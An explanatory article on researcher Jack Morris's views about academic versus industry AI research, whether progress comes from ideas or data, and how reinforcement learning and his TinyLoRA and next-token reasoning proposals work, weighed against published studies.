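# Jack Morris's posts on X about the direction of AI research

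## Who is Jack Morris, and what does he say about research in universities and companies?

Jack Morris is a researcher who studies language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He posts about AI research on X as @jxmnop and publishes papers as John X. Morris. He wrote many of his widely read posts while he was a doctoral student at Cornell University and working part-time at Meta. He has since co-founded Engram, a company that builds memory for language models.

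AI Engineer's conference profile *Jack Morris* outlines his career. As an undergraduate at the University of Virginia, Morris helped create TextAttack, an open-source toolkit for adversarial attacks on language models. Such an attack changes a text slightly, for example by swapping a word for a synonym, so that a model misreads it. After a residency at Google Brain, at the time one of Google's AI research groups, he went to Cornell for a doctorate. There he worked with Alexander Rush, who studies language processing, and Vitaly Shmatikov, who studies security and privacy. He spent part of the doctorate as a student researcher at FAIR, Meta's fundamental research group, and finished in 2025. Engram launched in June 2026.

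Morris writes in several places and often repeats an idea across them. The fullest account of his views on research careers is a 78-minute interview on the Latent Space podcast, *Information Theory for Language Models* (July 2025). The show notes list his X threads next to the papers and the essay they accompany. The threads cover graduate school, information theory, how much a model can memorise, and the essay, published on his Substack newsletter "Token for Token", in which he argues that AI advances through new datasets rather than new ideas. Morris joked in the interview that he had moved to Substack because publishing papers "wasn't doing it for me anymore", and that his one pledged subscriber turned out to be a former student.

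Other posts are just remarks on the industry. AI News' *We're not sure if open models are all you need* (2025) summarises a June 2025 post in which he argued that Google gets too little credit for building its own AI chip in 2015, which left it less dependent on Nvidia than its rivals. The same issue includes his joke that FAANG, the old acronym for the big technology companies, should now be MANGO (Meta, Anthropic, Netflix, Google, OpenAI).

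Morris's short posts are less precise than his longer explanations. He recalled on Latent Space that he had posted a few times that people shouldn't learn CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its graphics chips (GPUs), which do most of the computation in AI training. He explained there that learning CUDA is a great idea for anyone who can, and that people who deeply understand the newest GPUs are among the most employable in the world. He had meant that it's a poor place for most beginners to start. This is a much milder claim than the one in his posts, so it helps to read his threads alongside the longer versions where those exist.

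### How a language model is trained

Many of Morris's arguments depend on the difference between two kinds of training. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Its weights, also called parameters, are the millions or billions of numbers that together determine the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. Training means adjusting those numbers.

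In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the developer runs the model over a large amount of text and has it predict each token from the ones before. Suppose the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model, given the first five words, assigns "Paris" a probability of 0.2. The training program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 1.61. It then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty. If the probability rises to 0.25, the penalty drops to about 1.39. After trillions of such steps, the model has picked up grammar, a lot of facts and a fair amount of programming. It is now a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, since web pages often list them. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on example conversations and on people's judgements of which answer is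 better.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on the results of its own attempts. Suppose the developer gives the model the problem 17 × 24, and three of its eight attempts end in the right answer, 408. A verifier, a program that scores outputs automatically, gives those three a reward of 1 and the other five a reward of 0. In one common method, the training program subtracts the group's average reward, 0.375, from each reward, so each right attempt counts as +0.625 and each wrong one as −0.375. It then makes the tokens of the right attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely, without anyone showing the model how to multiply. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. For programming tasks, the verifier is usually a set of software tests.

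Researchers call this RL with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. It is central to making reasoning models, which write out intermediate thinking before they answer. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, started the rush to build them.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but not necessarily its training data. Morris said on Latent Space that a person can put Google's Gemma model on a laptop and still have no idea what text went into it. He and his colleagues worked on a simplified version of that problem. Some developers, including DeepSeek, release both a base model and a later version, and the difference between the two sets of weights reflects the data used in the training between them. For each document in a large web collection, the researchers worked out which way training on it would push the weights, and kept the documents that pushed towards the later version. A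 model trained on that selection came fairly close to the developer's later version but didn't match it.

### From universities to companies

Morris began his doctorate in 2021 because, as he told Latent Space, professors and PhD students then seemed to be doing much of the most important work. He was using models in the family of BERT, a Google language model with over 100 million parameters, and a university could easily train and run such models. Most research was open. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, and when Morris's grandmother asked him about it, he realised that ordinary people would now know about the field. From then on, in his account, academic resources often weren't enough to answer the questions researchers most wanted to ask, so much of the fundamental work moved into companies, and most of it stopped being public.

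Morris's explanation is model size. He said that a model with 100 million parameters, when asked who was president of the United States in 1990, will output "George Washington" however well its makers trained it, because it associates that name with the office. A model with 8 billion parameters can name every president and every capital. Researchers therefore can't use the smaller model to study how models store or use facts.

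Hardware makes the jump harder than it looks from the numbers. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 16 gigabytes, which fits on one good GPU. Training all of those weights in the standard way takes about sixteen bytes per parameter, or 128 gigabytes, because the program also has to store gradients and running averages. A typical data-centre GPU of the period had 80 gigabytes, so the student needs several GPUs working together. According to Morris, universities teach nothing about how to do that, and students learn it from the internet and from one another. He thought that most graduate students work on a single GPU, some on several in one machine, and almost none across machines, apart from a few with company affiliations. His adviser had to decide whether to buy last year's GPUs or this year's, and how many.

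Morris said that for about two years everyone in academia worked on smaller models "and none of it really mattered". By mid-2025 he thought things had settled down, because university groups could run and fine-tune models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

The claims that those years were wasted and that things have since settled down both need qualifying. Morris's best-known paper, on recovering text from embeddings, came out in 2023, in the middle of the supposedly wasted years, and he says it led some database companies to change their privacy policies. Universities had since caught up only with a model size that companies had long since passed. Two weeks before the interview came out, AI News reported the release of MiniMax-M1, a Chinese open-weight model with about 456 billion parameters, 57 times as many as the models Morris had in mind. Its developer put the cost of the reinforcement learning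 at $534,700, which the newsletter called notably low. That may be low for a company, but a doctoral student can't spend half a million dollars on one stage of training one model.

A company's private data can also shut outsiders out. In June 2025 Morris posted a widely circulated thread about reviewing papers for NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. According to AI News' *OpenAI releases Deep Research API (o3/o4-mini)* (2025), he had come across submissions written by language models, duplicate papers, and research that nobody could reproduce because it relied on a company's private data. One reviewer's batch of papers can't show how common these problems are, but the last one follows directly from the shift he describes, because referees have to take a result on trust when the data stays inside a company.

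His account is stronger on experiments that need scale than on where ideas come from. In the same interview, Morris spoke with great admiration of the Platonic representation hypothesis, the proposal that models converge on similar internal representations as they grow because they all learn from the same world. Researchers at MIT proposed it in 2024, well after the shift to companies, and one of Morris's own papers builds on it.

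### What a student can do without many GPUs

Morris had some fairly cynical advice for younger AI graduate students on the Latent Space podcast. He said they should wait for the next big shift in the field and then reimplement it as fast as possible. He gave the example of reasoning models. After o1 came out, researchers first worked out how to reproduce it, and then published on the right data, tests and training schemes. Nobody has much of a head start in a field less than a year old. Morris doubted that this strategy was the best way to do science, but called it "probably the best way to play the sort of academic game".

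The host, Swyx, mostly agreed, and mentioned recent Stanford students whose new company was valued at $500 million before it had a product. He also said that people in industry tell students to give up on models, build a good benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models), use it to get hired, and work on models later.

Morris followed neither piece of advice and instead looked for a question that nobody else was working on. This took about a year and a half of proposals, many of which his adviser turned down. A university that follows the first piece of advice will always be a step behind the companies, and the advantage of a young field shrinks as more students enter it.

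The proposal that survived concerned embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, and search systems use it to find passages with similar meanings. Start-ups were then raising large sums to store embeddings for their customers, and some applications exchanged embeddings instead of the customers' text. Morris wanted to know whether someone who stole the embeddings could recover the text from them.

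A rough calculation made it look possible to recover text from its embedding. An OpenAI embedding had 1,536 numbers, and at 16 bits each that makes 24,576 bits, or about 3 kilobytes. (Morris said 20 kilobytes in the interview, which looks like a mix-up of bits and bytes.) A passage of 32 tokens is only about 130 characters long, so 3 kilobytes is more than twenty times the space it needs. The researchers also noticed that when they turned their best guess at the text back into an embedding, the result was far from the target. They could measure this error, so a better method could use it to improve the guess.

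The score was stuck at about 30 for months. Morris once got it to 35 and thought he was finished, but his adviser told him that he couldn't invent a new problem and then report a gain of five points on it. The score eventually reached about 97. According to AI Engineer, the method recovered 92% of the 32-token passages exactly and exposed sensitive information in clinical text. It works only if the attacker knows which model made the embeddings and can query it many times, and Morris agreed that nobody will recover a whole book from one short list of numbers.

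The project was practical for a student because it was a study of models that other people had already paid to train. The work on recovering training data from weights was practical for the same reason.

Some of the research Morris recommends needs hardly any hardware. He would like someone to define information for deep learning, as Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, did for telephone lines with the concept of the bit. In Shannon's theory, a paragraph about New York and an encrypted copy of it hold the same information, even though a reader without the key can use only the original. A 2020 paper, *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed measuring how much information a reader with limited computing power can extract. Morris thinks this may help explain why pretraining works: it makes the information in new data easier to extract. He told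 Latent Space that he was about to graduate without having found the right definition, and invited listeners to try.

### Curiosity, prestige and pay

Morris said the embedding project convinced him that graduate school had been the right choice and made him want to do research forever. He also said that every researcher wants a "cute new method" that beats the old ones on the same data, but he thinks the big advances have never looked like that. Muon, a training algorithm that Morris praised in the interview, began as a blog post rather than a journal article. Another poster, quoted by AI News, used it to argue that researchers should "optimize for impact, not prestige".

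In Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025), engineering professors and department heads at Johns Hopkins, Chicago, Northwestern and New York University disagreed about whether company offers were draining their departments. Some saw a brain drain, and said that the people who leave would have trained the next generation of PhD students and that their work now serves a company's profits with no public benefit. Others saw universities as a thriving part of a booming job market. Morris's account fits better with the first view, although he complains less about pay than about openness and equipment such as GPUs, which universities could still lack even if they matched company salaries.

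Jad Tarifi, who founded Google's first generative-AI team, goes further and warns students against starting a doctorate at all. He told Fortune that the technology moves so fast they could end up "throwing away" years of their lives. ChatGPT arrived in the middle of Morris's own PhD and changed which questions were worth asking, but he is still glad he went. However, he chose a problem that was still worth studying afterward, and he left with a public following and several job options, so his case is weak evidence of how an average student would fare.

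When the interview came out, Swyx introduced Morris as a student deciding which lab to join. He instead started a company with other academics. General Catalyst's *Our Investment in Engram* (2026) names co-founders from Stanford, MIT and Cornell who "left academia", and adds that they have since drawn senior researchers away from tenure. General Catalyst, as an investor, has an interest in making this sound impressive, but it is more or less the drain from universities that half of Fortune's professors were worried about. However, the research that General Catalyst credits as the basis of the company includes work the founders did at universities.

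Andy Konwinski, who co-founded Databricks and Perplexity, is pushing the opposite way. Earlier the same month, *Billionaire Databricks and Perplexity Co-Founder Pitches AI Researchers* (Bratton, 2026) described his campaign to persuade researchers not to work for Big Tech and to publish more of their results openly. Open publication would help with the papers that Morris couldn't check as a reviewer. It would do less for a student with one GPU, who could read every detail of a 456-billion-parameter model but still couldn't train one.

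## Does progress in AI come from new ideas or from new data?

Morris thinks progress in AI comes from new data. He made the case in an April 2025 essay on his newsletter, which Freethink reprinted as *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*. He writes that most people credit AI's progress to a steady supply of ideas from universities and companies. He agrees that research has made models much cheaper, citing examples such as Muon and FlashAttention, a Stanford method for using memory more efficiently. But he counts only four real breakthroughs, and pairs each with a source of data that nobody had used at scale before.

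| Breakthrough | Landmark | New source of data |
|---|---|---|
| Deep neural networks | AlexNet, 2012 | ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images |
| Transformers, the design behind most language models | Google's 2017 paper, then BERT and GPT | Text from the web |
| Learning from human feedback | OpenAI's InstructGPT, 2022 | People's judgements of which text is good |
| Reasoning | OpenAI's o1, 2024 | Verifiers, such as calculators and compilers |

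Morris finds that all four rely on just two methods. The first, supervised learning, adjusts a model to match known answers, such as the label on an image or the next word of a web page. He traces the usual penalty for wrong answers, the negative logarithm, to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s. The second is reinforcement learning, and he dates the version used in language models to 1992.

Morris reasons that if the methods were old, the data made the difference. Without AlexNet or the transformer, researchers might have found some other design that could learn from ImageNet or the web. He also cites a team that spent about a year on a rival to the transformer and got about the same performance from the same data. He takes this as a hint that each dataset limits how much any model can learn from it. So he expects the next big shift to come from new data. His candidates are video, since people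 upload about 500 hours of it to YouTube every minute, and data that robots collect through cameras and sensors.

### Old methods and new data

Morris counts a method as old once someone has published the mathematics, but he counts data as new until someone trains on it at scale. If he dated data the way he dates methods, compilers, which have existed since the 1950s, would be decades older than the reinforcement learning he pairs them with. The transformer would be as new as training on the whole web if he dated it by its first use at scale. Shannon's mathematics covers how to score a prediction but not how to make a good one, which the transformer did in a new way.

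AlexNet fits the theory badly too. It won the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which the entrants used the same collection of images. According to Wikipedia, as quoted in the forum post *Implementing old methods more vigorously*, AlexNet's top five guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of images, and the runner-up's error rate was more than 10.8 percentage points higher. The data can't explain that gap. Wikipedia credits the network's depth and the GPUs that made such a deep network practical to train.

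The choice between ideas and data leaves out an obvious third factor, computing power. Willison (2024) quotes Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who recalled that in about 2011 he wouldn't have known what to do with a computer ten times bigger. After OpenAI's GPT-3 paper in 2020 he would have known, because a larger model of the same kind did better on a wide range of tasks. GPT-3 was a huge jump, but it isn't on Morris's list and wouldn't fit its pattern, because it used a familiar design and learned mostly from web text, as its predecessor had. Leaving it out makes the list of four look somewhat selective.

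It's also a stretch to call a verifier a dataset. A verifier is a program and contains no examples, whereas ImageNet is a fixed collection of them. The model writes its own attempts, so developers can get more training material by running it longer. They still have to collect problems with checkable answers, and in that sense reasoning models opened up a new source of data. But if anything that yields a training signal counts as data, every successful training method has its own data, and no breakthrough could count against the theory.

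### An earlier version with dates

Alexander Wissner-Gross, a computer scientist, made a similar argument about a decade earlier in Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*. He calculated the age of the main algorithm and the main dataset at the time of each of six famous advances.

| Advance | Age of algorithm (years) | Age of dataset (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov at chess, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
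| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet classifies objects, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | 23 | 2 |

On average, the breakthroughs came about 18 years after their algorithms and under 3 years after their datasets, and Wissner-Gross suggested that a shortage of good data had been holding the field back. His dates have the same weakness as Morris's. He dates Watson's text from its latest update, but for five of the six advances he dates the algorithm from the first publication of an earlier one, of which the system used a variant. Google gathered its translation data in the year of the breakthrough, perhaps because its engineers already knew what they wanted to build. Slow computers could also explain the long waits between an algorithm and its success. The Atari "dataset" is a set of more than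 fifty games, which stretches the word much as Morris does when he applies it to verifiers.

Wissner-Gross also predicted that existing algorithms and hardware might be enough for machines to write long compositions and complete standardised exams within a few years, if someone trained them on the right text. Machines did learn to do both, but they were transformers, which Google introduced after he made the prediction.

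### Could another design have done the same job?

Morris names two alternatives to the transformer, the LSTM and the state-space model. The LSTM is an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a fixed-size memory forward. The state-space model also has a fixed-size memory but is easier to train on modern chips. A transformer instead uses attention, which gives it direct access to every earlier token.

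The evidence on LSTMs goes against Morris. Earlier researchers had estimated that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of this gain by training small models with and without particular improvements. Most improvements saved less than half the computation. The advantage of switching from LSTMs to transformers, however, grew with the size of the training run. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach one level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one.

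The researchers then extended these trends to about 10²² FLOPs (arithmetic operations), the typical size of a training run for notable models in 2023. At that size, switching from LSTMs to an early kind of transformer would cut the computation needed by a factor of 352, out of a total gain of about 3,360. Because such gains multiply, the researchers compare their logarithms. Log 352 is 72% of log 3,360, so the switch accounts for 72% of the gain they could trace. If cost rises in step with computation, a $100,000 training run would have cost about $35 million with an LSTM. Researchers might have "settled with LSTMs", as Morris puts it, but they would have got much weaker models for the same money.

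The exact factor is uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOPs, so the estimate depends on a very long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues also concede that better tuning might help the LSTM. Still, the LSTM would have to improve enormously to catch up.

State-space models are better evidence for Morris's view. Hazy Research's *Is AI Rare or Everywhere?* (2023), a post from a Stanford laboratory, argued that researchers could have reached the behaviour of modern language models by many routes. Later tests partly support this. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) compared 64 models of up to 8 billion parameters. The largest version of Mamba2, a state-space model, averaged 67.3 on 13 standard benchmarks, while a plain transformer averaged 66.9.

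The transformer was better at using what it had just read, though. It scored 64.7 to the other model's 61.4 on a set of tests that includes answering questions about a passage. Allen-Zhu also hid a few short statements about people's birth years among 500 unrelated tokens and asked for one of the years. Every model with a fixed-size memory did worse than the transformers of the same size. Without transformers, chatbots might have known plenty of facts but been unable to reliably answer questions about a two-page letter.

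### Does a dataset have a ceiling?

Morris doesn't name the model that tied with the transformer, but his description fits the one in *Pretraining Without Attention* (2022) by Wang, Yan and colleagues, including Morris's adviser, Alexander Rush. The researchers trained a state-space model and a BERT-style transformer of about the same size on the same text. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, both averaged 83.3 after 11 billion tokens of training and 84.8 after 29 billion.

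Neither model had hit a limit at 83.3, since the state-space model's average rose to 85.8 when the researchers trained it for longer on the same collection of text. A simpler state-space model, without the gates that Wang and colleagues added, got only 77.2 from the same 11 billion tokens. The two models with tied averages also had different strengths. After 11 billion tokens, the state-space model was 4.6 points ahead at judging whether sentences are grammatical, and 3 points behind on one test of whether a statement follows from another. If both models had learned everything in the data, they would presumably have the same strengths.

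Allen-Zhu got more out of fixed data by changing the model's design. Each token's internal representation received a little information directly from the three tokens before it, which added less than 0.2% to the number of parameters. With that change, an 8-billion-parameter transformer needed about 30% fewer tokens to match the plain version's best final score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Another of Allen-Zhu's recommendations, to put reasoning examples into the pretraining data early, is closer to Morris's view. Allen-Zhu recommends this because none of the models could reliably combine two facts from a short text without writing out the steps.

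There must be a limit to what a model can learn from a finite collection of text, but nobody knows how close today's models are to it. In *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubts that models have become much better at learning from a given amount of data, and thinks that developers have mostly broadened and improved the data instead. His view matches Morris's account of the past, but it also suggests that new ideas could still contribute a lot, since a child learns to talk from far fewer words than a model is trained on.

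### Measuring the two

Patel and a co-author tested the question more directly in September 2026, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a published model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models using different combinations of the two. At their largest budget, 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the newest data cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for the newest model recipe.

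This is good evidence that data matters, but most of the data isn't new in Morris's sense, because most of the collections are selections from the same crawl of the web. The later collections are better largely because researchers found better ways to extract and filter pages. One new idea was to train a program to predict which pages will improve a model.

Patel's comparison begins with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it leaves out the largest gain that Gundlach and colleagues found. They, however, ran no experiments on data. The factor of 12.0 may also be smaller for bigger models, which have more capacity for low-quality text. Patel and his co-author think model research mattered mainly because it made very large training runs possible.

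Beren goes further in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, arguing that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really better data. Epoch AI finds this plausible but thinks that a few changes whose benefits grow with scale matter too. New data and new ideas are hard to separate in one of Epoch's examples, DistilBERT, a smaller copy of BERT. It was trained on the larger model's outputs, which were new data, but using them that way was also a new idea. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of the training computation.

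### What Hacker News made of it

The essay got a big response on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, where bilsbie's thread *There are no new ideas in AI, only new datasets* (2025) collected 490 points and 289 comments. One commenter, seydor, objected to Morris's picture of scientists sharing their findings openly, writing that companies may announce results that make them look good but no longer share the methods. This is a serious problem for the essay, because outsiders can't tell whether companies have no new ideas or just aren't publishing them. The omission is odd, since Morris himself complains that so much research has disappeared into companies.

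Another commenter, kevmo314, said that the approach in one reinforcement-learning proposal wasn't new, but that it could now be run with a reasonable amount of computing power. That supports Morris's view that the ideas are old, but credits hardware for the progress. In the same thread, strangescript wrote that papers on model design contain a flood of new ideas, though few yield interesting results. Morris could accept that, since he agrees that people invent methods and argues only that most of them don't matter much.

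The broadest objection came from EternalFury, who cited experiments by John Carmack, a game programmer turned AI researcher. Carmack trained models to play a video game at a superhuman level, then gave them a new level or a different game. According to EternalFury, the earlier training made them worse at the new task. If that holds generally, adding more sources of data gives models a collection of separate skills, and they will need a new idea to learn new skills quickly. Another commenter replied that Carmack hadn't used suitable or up-to-date models, so the result may not apply to large ones.

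### Benchmarks, agents and AGI

Morris is also sceptical about how people measure progress. His essay includes a chart from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in which the length of the tasks AI can do doubles every seven months. He adds that anyone who thinks they can run an autonomous agent for an hour without intervention in April 2025 "is fooling themselves". (An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser.)

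METR measures how long each task takes a skilled person, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The chart therefore doesn't show how long an agent can work unattended. An agent with a one-hour score might finish an hour's work in five minutes, or spend three hours failing at it. Morris's practical point still holds despite the mix-up, because nobody can safely leave an agent unattended if it fails half the time.

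Two months earlier, in *Please Stop Talking About AGI*, Morris (2025) complained that artificial general intelligence has no agreed definition, so there's little use in guessing when it will arrive. He would rather track how much human input an AI system needs for each useful piece of output, an approach he models on self-driving cars. In about 2017, several companies promised full autonomy within a year. When it didn't arrive, people in the field began to count the miles a car drives between human interventions. He leaves open whether the need for human input will ever fall to zero.

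The same essay discusses an argument by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that long outputs are bound to fail because every token adds another chance of error. If each token has a 0.001 probability of being wrong, a 1,000-token answer is free of errors about 37% of the time and a 10,000-token answer almost never is. The calculation assumes that a model can't notice and fix its mistakes. Reasoning models often can, and a program that passes its tests has succeeded even if the model made many failed attempts first.

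As further evidence of hype, Morris notes in the datasets essay that models had scored only 5% on the latest mathematics olympiad. Olympiads require written proofs, and a model trained with a verifier that checks only the final answer isn't rewarded for writing sound ones. According to a summary of Odd Lots' *Jack Morris on Finding the Next Big AI Breakthrough* (2025), he complained more broadly that September that benchmarks often fail to capture how useful a model is in practice. Allen-Zhu's birth-year test supports this complaint, but it also counts against Morris's argument for a ceiling, which relies on two models having similar benchmark scores.

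Both of his 2025 examples are now out of date. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem in analysis open since 1991. Agents have also improved quickly on the Remote Labor Index, which tests them on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3%.

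Verifiers probably explain more of this progress than any new source of data. A day after OpenAI's models found the proof, a version of it existed in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Such a checker can also supply rewards during training, for sound proofs as well as right answers. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, described a supply chain of companies building environments where agents practice using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. According to Dwarkesh Podcast, many of the gains of the last two years came from reinforcement learning. Companies publish too little about their training for anyone to tell how much came from verifiers and how much from larger models or better text.

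Morris had expected some of this, writing that researchers would spend 2025 and 2026 competing to find and verify "everything that might be verified". Companies did roughly that. But this was more work on the fourth source in his list, and the gains in mathematics and office work did not require data from YouTube or robots. Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the AlexNet paper and co-founded OpenAI, expects the next stage to depend on ideas. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and predicted another age of research from 2026.

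## What does reinforcement learning add, and how did he propose to scale it?

For about a year, Morris thought reinforcement learning (RL) added little. In *How to scale RL to 10^26 FLOPs* (2025), he admits that he had been a "scale maximalist" who believed all that mattered was training bigger models on more data. When OpenAI released o1, he wasn't surprised that a model did better at hard maths if it could write more before answering, since every extra token lets it do more computation. He saw reasoning models as a stopgap until the hardware for bigger models arrived. A few months of RL research at Meta changed his mind, and he wrote that models trained with RL are "clearly learning something that they're not getting from pretraining".

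Later in the same essay, he says one of the beliefs behind his proposal is that RL with a verifier is "just a way to elicit capabilities that already exist within models". This is in tension with his earlier statement. He could reconcile the two by saying that pretraining supplies the skills and RL teaches the model to apply them while it thinks, but he doesn't say this explicitly in the essay.

### Does RL teach a model anything new?

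Researchers often test this by giving the base model many attempts at a problem. If it succeeds once in 1,024 tries and the RL-trained version succeeds on the first, RL has made success more likely on a problem the base model could already solve.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 maths problems for 200 steps. On most maths tests, the trained model got more answers right on the first attempt than the base model but solved fewer problems when each had 1,024 attempts. The average number of different strategies it used on a question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of its answers used a strategy that the base model hadn't used on that question, but the base model had only 16 attempts. A strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 44% of sets of 16 attempts.

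*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), by Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, gives better evidence of new skills. The researchers pretrained a small model from scratch, so they knew everything it had seen. The model had to shrink a string of letters to a single letter using fixed rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". They capped its output at 256 tokens and made the harder problems too long to solve one rule at a time. The pretrained model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, it could reliably solve problems of that difficulty within 16 attempts, because it had learned to merge rules and go from "bae" to "a" in one step, without ever being shown a merged step.

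Merged steps began to spread only after about 5,000 training iterations and didn't overtake single rules until about 12,500. Iterations on a toy model and a 14-billion-parameter model aren't directly comparable, but a run of 200 steps may be too short to show what RL can build. Abdulsalam and colleagues got a similar result with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that simplified logic circuits.

How much RL can add also depends on pretraining. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model trained on an extra 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text gained much more from RL on maths than a model four times its size without that extra training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that for models trained on chess games, pretraining loss was a good predictor of performance after a given amount of RL. So Morris's second statement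 is a fair description of short RL runs, but in longer runs models can combine existing skills into new ones.

### Thirteen parameters

Morris's own later experiments show how little RL sometimes has to change. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced TinyLoRA, an extreme version of LoRA, a common method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small correction to them. Even the smallest ordinary LoRA has about 3 million trainable numbers for an 8-billion-parameter model. TinyLoRA replaces each weight matrix W with

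W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

Here U, Σ and V come from W, and the P matrices are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the v values, which many layers can share.

With 13 such numbers, which take up 26 bytes, RL raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, from 76% to 91%. Supervised learning with 13 numbers reached only 83%. The researchers' explanation is that a right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit of information per attempt, but that bit is relevant to solving the problem. Supervised learning makes the model imitate everything in a worked solution, including wording that has nothing to do with the answer.

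Twenty-six bytes are too few to teach a model arithmetic. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers. The 18-byte instruction "Think step by step" can also improve a model's maths.

The headline result slightly overstates the method's effect. In the paper's other set of results, training 13 numbers raises the same model's GSM8K score from 88.2% to 91.8%, so much of the 15-point gain may come from something as shallow as how the model formats its answers. The style theory also fits some models better than others. For Qwen's specialised maths model, training 196 numbers gave only 29% of the average gain from training all the weights. Llama models needed about ten times as many numbers as Qwen models, perhaps because Qwen's developers had pretrained their models on similar problems. All the tests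 were in maths.

With so few numbers to find, a developer may not need the usual training procedure. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) searches for the numbers directly with Bayesian optimisation, a method for choosing which settings to try next.

### Why RL was hard to scale

In his June 2025 essay *Superintelligence From First Principles*, Morris considered how RL might eventually help reach superintelligence, meaning a model that outperforms people at every task. According to a reader's notes on the essay, he thought supervised learning was more efficient, but that it needs vast amounts of data and pulls a model towards the average human response. RL can take a model beyond that average. People could score its outputs, since they may recognise a superhuman answer even if they couldn't have produced it, but this is expensive and brings in their biases. A game like Go needs no human judge because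 the rules decide who won, so he asked whether someone could collect every task that a program can score and train a model to be superhuman at all of them.

In the July essay, Morris explains why this is difficult. His example is OpenThoughts, a large dataset for training reasoning models that covers only code, maths, science and puzzles. No program can reliably judge whether an essay is good. Researchers also don't know which tasks to combine or how much each new example helps. One team trained a good maths model on a single problem.

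RL runs in 2025 were also short, usually stopping after a few hundred or a few thousand steps, while pretraining often takes millions. In each step the model has to generate long answers before it can learn from them. For programming tasks, expensive GPUs may also sit idle while the code compiles and the tests run.

The 10²⁶ FLOPs in the title is roughly what Morris believed xAI had spent on training Grok 3. He estimates that an Nvidia B200 server costs $500,000 and performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second. At that rate, a single server would need 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years. A thousand servers, costing $500 million, could finish in 12 days at full capacity. If slow generation and testing limited them to a tenth of that capacity, they would need about four months.

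### Reasoning with next-token prediction

Morris wanted to avoid building and balancing hundreds of separate environments. His alternative, reasoning with next-token prediction (RNTP), uses ordinary text, which already contains its own answers. The model reads part of a web page, thinks, and then predicts what comes next. Training rewards the thinking if it leads to a good prediction.

Suppose a page reads "The trial enrolled 48 patients and a quarter dropped out, leaving", the next token is "36", and the model gives "36" a probability of 0.05 without thinking, for a loss of 3.00. If it first works out that a quarter of 48 is 12 and 48 minus 12 is 36, the probability might rise to 0.60 and the loss fall to 0.51. The model earns a reward for this thinking, and nobody has to label the page as a maths problem.

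Morris leaves most of the design open. The reward could depend on the model's confidence in the right token, on how many tokens in a row it gets right, or on how closely its text resembles the original. He doesn't know how often a model should stop to think within a passage, or how many times it can reuse a passage before memorising it. Many tokens are so easy that thinking about them is a waste, and others are impossible to guess. He hopes that with enough training these details won't matter much.

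A month earlier, a team led by researchers at Microsoft Research had published something similar in *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong et al., 2025). They rewarded a model for correctly predicting the next token after thinking. Morris called the title "academic titlegrabbing" and said the team had only fine-tuned one model, on a small part of one maths dataset, to do better on multiple-choice questions.

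He was right that this wasn't pretraining. The researchers took a 14-billion-parameter model that could already reason and trained it for 1,000 steps on text from 4,428 competition problems and their solutions. At 256 positions per step, it trained on about a quarter of a million tokens, compared with trillions in pretraining. But he was wrong about the multiple-choice questions, which the researchers used only for testing.

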